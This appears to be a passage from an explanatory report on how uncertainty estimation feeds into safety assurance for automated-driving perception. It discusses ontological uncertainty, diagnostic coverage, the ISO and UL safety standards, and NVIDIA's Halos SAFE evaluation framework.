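| What the system reports for a car | Probability |
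|---|---|
| Car | 90% |
| Pedestrian | 0.5% |
| Nothing | 4.5% |
| Either car or pedestrian | 5% |

The last row represents the engineers' epistemic uncertainty about how well the classifier works, and is not something the classifier can output. It means that the classifier recognises between 90% and 95% of cars. Tests with more cars would narrow this range, but they wouldn't show what belongs in the reserved 10%. The engineers would have to study what else appears on the road and extend the model to include it.

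Under the usual two-way division, most ontological uncertainty would count as epistemic, since somebody could learn about the missing objects. Gansch and Adee accept that the boundary is blurred, but they separate the two kinds of uncertainty because each needs a different remedy. In the earlier example of a loose horse, recording thousands more streets would not help if annotators had no label for horses.

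Gansch and Adee think that tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because a system contains only what its designers knew. They prefer removal during use, which means watching for surprises in the field and updating the cars. A developer can estimate the chance of further surprises with the Good–Turing formula, a standard statistical method. If 10,000 recorded objects include 30 that are each the only example of their type, the chance that the next object belongs to a new type is about 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. The method requires people to identify the unusual objects, and the estimate applies only to roads like those recorded.

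### Uncertainty as a fault detector

In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, presented at the same 2020 conference, Aravantinos and Schlicht complained that papers on uncertainty often mention safety without explaining the connection. They gave Kendall and Gal's paper as one example. They also objected to the idea of making a neural network safe, because only the whole system can be safe or unsafe.

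They compare an uncertainty estimate to the diagnostics that engineers use for hardware. Engineers normally expect software to fail in a repeatable way, so when they find a fault they fix it. A neural network is software too, but moving a pedestrian slightly in the image can change its answer unpredictably, much as hardware can fail when conditions seem identical. An uncertainty estimate could warn of such a failure while the car is driving. Developing this safeguard takes three steps:

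1. List the faults that matter, such as missing a pedestrian or mistaking a car for one.
2. Set a threshold on the uncertainty and measure what share of each fault it detects. Safety engineers call this share the diagnostic coverage.
3. Design the car's reaction, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor.

Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If 90% of these misses are detected (the diagnostic coverage) and the system's reaction prevents harm in 95% of the detected cases, 1.45 dangerous misses remain per 10,000 pedestrians. Perfect coverage would still leave 0.5, because the reaction sometimes fails. Both figures are the same whether the misses come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

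Aravantinos and Schlicht consider measuring coverage more promising than trying to prove that an uncertainty value is realistic, because nobody can look up the correct value. Coverage is zero for pedestrians the detector misses, since they have no box and therefore no uncertainty value. But a test measures coverage only for faults that somebody thought to include, such as leaving trams out of the training set.

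### What standards and regulations ask for

The main international standards divide safety by the cause of harm. The table follows the account in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (March 2025).

| Document | What it covers | Limitation for Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in hardware and software | Assumes that the intended behaviour is already safe |
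| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from perception and decision-making that perform poorly even without a fault | Is vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the car into requirements for its parts |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Artificial intelligence in vehicles, with more attention to data and tools | Assumes that those requirements already exist |

ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they find, which the BMW engineers consider unsuitable for perception. For example, a manufacturer might require the car to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and measure the distance to within one metre. Enough testing would always find violations, however much the system had improved. ISO 21448 fits this problem better because it focuses on situations that cause poor performance. It also calls for developers to repeat the analysis as they learn more, including from cars already in use.

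UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Topan and colleagues list it with the three ISO documents as a basis for structuring the argument. To show that simulated tests are credible, they also draw on two United Nations rules, Regulation 171 on driver assistance and the regulation on automated driving systems. The evidence they describe includes comparing simulations with physical tests, quantifying uncertainty, and adding safety margins where that uncertainty affects the interpretation. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users.

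Neither company's account mentions a requirement to report aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. The requirements they describe concern hazards, error rates and the quality of evidence, and a developer could address all of these with a combined estimate. But both accounts are summaries, and regulations change, so a manufacturer would have to check the full text of the current rules wherever it sells its cars.

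### Halos SAFE

NVIDIA presented Halos SAFE (Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation) in Berlin in October 2026. The technical brief by Topan and colleagues appears to describe the same framework under a slightly different name. The framework combines road tests, simulation and monitoring of customers' cars, because a target of one fatality per 10 million to 100 million hours is too demanding to verify by test driving alone.

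The brief sets separate targets for different kinds of failure. One example target allows one dangerous conflict every 20,000 hours when a car crosses intersections without a protected right of way. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 60,000 hours without such a conflict. The hours must reflect where customers drive, since extra motorway driving would provide little evidence about intersections.

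Simulation makes some of this testing practical, but the type of simulation depends on the claim. To count false braking, the developer can replay a recording and check whether the brakes would have come on. To test an intersection, the developer needs a simulation in which other road users react to the car. Topan and colleagues check realism by repeating a recorded drive in the simulator with the same vehicle and software, and measuring how much the result differs. They also check whether an acceptable average hides a danger to one group. They cite safety researcher Philip Koopman's example of a car that is safer than human drivers overall, but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

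The evaluation is one part of a larger system. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes redundant hardware and independent safety checks alongside its Alpamayo driving model. In Gansch and Adee's scheme, these are forms of uncertainty tolerance, and monitoring customers' cars is a form of uncertainty removal.

There is little outside evidence yet of how well the framework works. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has assessed NVIDIA's safety planning for a Level 4 system, but that assessment does not establish that the system is safe. *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?*, a French report on the launch, notes that Halos SAFE is neither a certification nor a guarantee of safety. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European projects using NVIDIA's driving platform is yet a full commercial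 service, and that most still need regulatory approval.

In their technical brief, Topan and colleagues match remedies to test results, without using the words "aleatoric" or "epistemic". If there are too few recordings of rain, the developer collects or generates more. If the car performs too poorly at a type of intersection, the developer improves the system or has the driver take over there. For rain, the same approach would mean gathering enough data to measure the failure rate, then keeping the car out of rain if the engineers could not get that rate low enough.
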